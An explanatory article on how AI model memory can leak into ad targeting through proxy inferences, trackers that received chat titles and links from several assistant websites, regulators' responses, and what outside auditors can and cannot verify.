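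Suppose a company bars the use of financial distress in ad targeting. Its filter correctly removes "lost job" and "behind on rent" but lets three other entries through. The numbers below are invented and start from a base rate of 2% of users behind on rent.

| Entry that passes the filter | Users behind on rent who have it | Other users who have it | Chance this user is behind on rent, counting the entries so far |
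|---|---|---|---|
| Wants dinners under $2 | 60% | 20% | 6% |
| Free on weekday mornings | 50% | 10% | 23% |
| Selling a bike and a sofa | 30% | 5% | 65% |

The calculation treats the three entries as independent within each group. In reality they overlap, since a student moving out of an apartment could match all three, so the true chance would probably be lower. But an assistant may hold hundreds of entries.

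The ad system can target these users without inferring that they are behind on rent. If people with these entries click on loan ads more often, a model trained on clicks will rate the lender's ads as more relevant to them. The filter can't catch this because the model never produces the words "behind on rent".

Language models are also good at inferring things people don't state. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could infer traits such as location and income from Reddit comments, with about 85% accuracy on its first guess. One of their examples mentioned waiting to make a "hook turn", a traffic maneuver associated with Melbourne. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark for privacy risks that emerge across sessions with an assistant.

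A more reliable limit would restrict which ads memory can influence instead of which facts it can use. If no stored memory can raise the score of any loan ad, it doesn't matter how the system might have detected the debt. This limit would also stop memory from helping a credit union with fair terms, but that seems acceptable because the credit union could still advertise beside a conversation about loans.

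### Chat titles and links that reached trackers

All these limits govern what a company does with memory on purpose. Conversations can also reach advertising companies through trackers, pieces of code that report what people do on a website or in an app. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (2026), Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, mostly at the Madrid research institute IMDEA Networks, examined nine assistants in the browser and eight of them as Android apps.

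Tests run in Spain in May 2026 used questions about health and varied the account type and cookie choices. Every service contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps also passed on material from conversations, such as links, titles or prompts, often with an identifier that could tie it to a person.

Zahn reports in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* that five websites, including those of the three assistants in the title, passed on chat links. Grok, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat passed on chat titles. When a user shared a Grok conversation, the page also sent a screenshot and the latest prompt to Google, Meta and TikTok. The researchers have no evidence that the recipients read the conversations.

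A link exposes the most when anyone who has it can open the chat, which was the default on Grok. On ChatGPT and Claude, only the owner can open the chat unless they share it, according to LeakyLM, the website where the team published its first results in May. A title can also reveal private information by itself. If an assistant names the budgeting chat "Catching up on two months' rent", a tracker that routinely collects page titles will receive it. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), another study of chatbot websites, found that many leaks happen unintentionally in this way. A "not for ads" label on the memory entry would not prevent this, because the title never passes through memory.

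Rejecting non-essential cookies left 80.8% of the outside services active, Rijo (2026) reported in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*. That figure somewhat overstates the flow to other companies, because the researchers counted Google's ad and analytics services as outside services even for Gemini, Google's own assistant. Claude has no ads, but if users accepted all cookies, its website was set up to forward data about their activity to eleven outside services, most of them advertising platforms. LeakyLM notes that Anthropic's settings excluded chat titles and that rejecting cookies stopped this forwarding. Claude still sent chat links to Intercom, a customer-support service, after users rejected cookies.

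The companies are known to have done little in response. *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the researchers notified xAI, which makes Grok, in April and had received no reply by the time of the September manuscript. Grok's links were still public on September 10. Perplexity stopped sending chat links to Meta on April 3, possibly because of an American class action. OpenAI added a passage about outside trackers to its privacy policy in August, but the researchers don't know whether their work prompted it.

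The team reported its findings to European and British data protection authorities in April. On May 27, Spain's regulator, the AEPD, cited the work and asked for the issue to go before a June 6 meeting of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. Cornelißen found no record in the study of what came of the request. In late September, *Investigadores españoles demuestran que ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude y otras IA filtran datos* (del Castillo, 2026) reported that European authorities were analyzing the findings.

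### What outsiders can check

The IMDEA team could detect these leaks because they come from a browser or phone, whose owner can inspect the data it sends. The company selects ads on its own servers, so outsiders see only the results.

| Limit | What outsiders can test | What depends on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stores, labels and permission checks | Whether the assistant brings up a fact in the wrong conversation | Which stores the ad system reads |
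| Sensitive-category filters | Whether accounts with and without a debt get different ads | Which inferences the system uses |
| Deletion | Whether the assistant can still produce a deleted fact | Whether ad labels derived from it are gone |
| Ad settings | Whether changing one changes the ads | What the ad system still receives |
| Limits on trackers | What the browser or app sends | What the company's servers forward |

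Comparing accounts is the best of these tests for targeting, but it takes many conversations. The audit that linked ChatGPT's ads to income collected only about one ad for every 35 conversations. At that rate, researchers would need fewer than 10,000 conversations to detect that a remembered debt raised the share of loan ads from 2% to 10%, but about 270,000 to detect a rise from 2% to 3%. A company could therefore break its promise in small ways for a long time before anyone outside could show it.

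An auditor with access to the company's systems could do much better by taking an auction that a lender won and rerunning it without the rent arrears or anything derived from them. If a grocer wins the second time, the arrears determined which ad the user saw.
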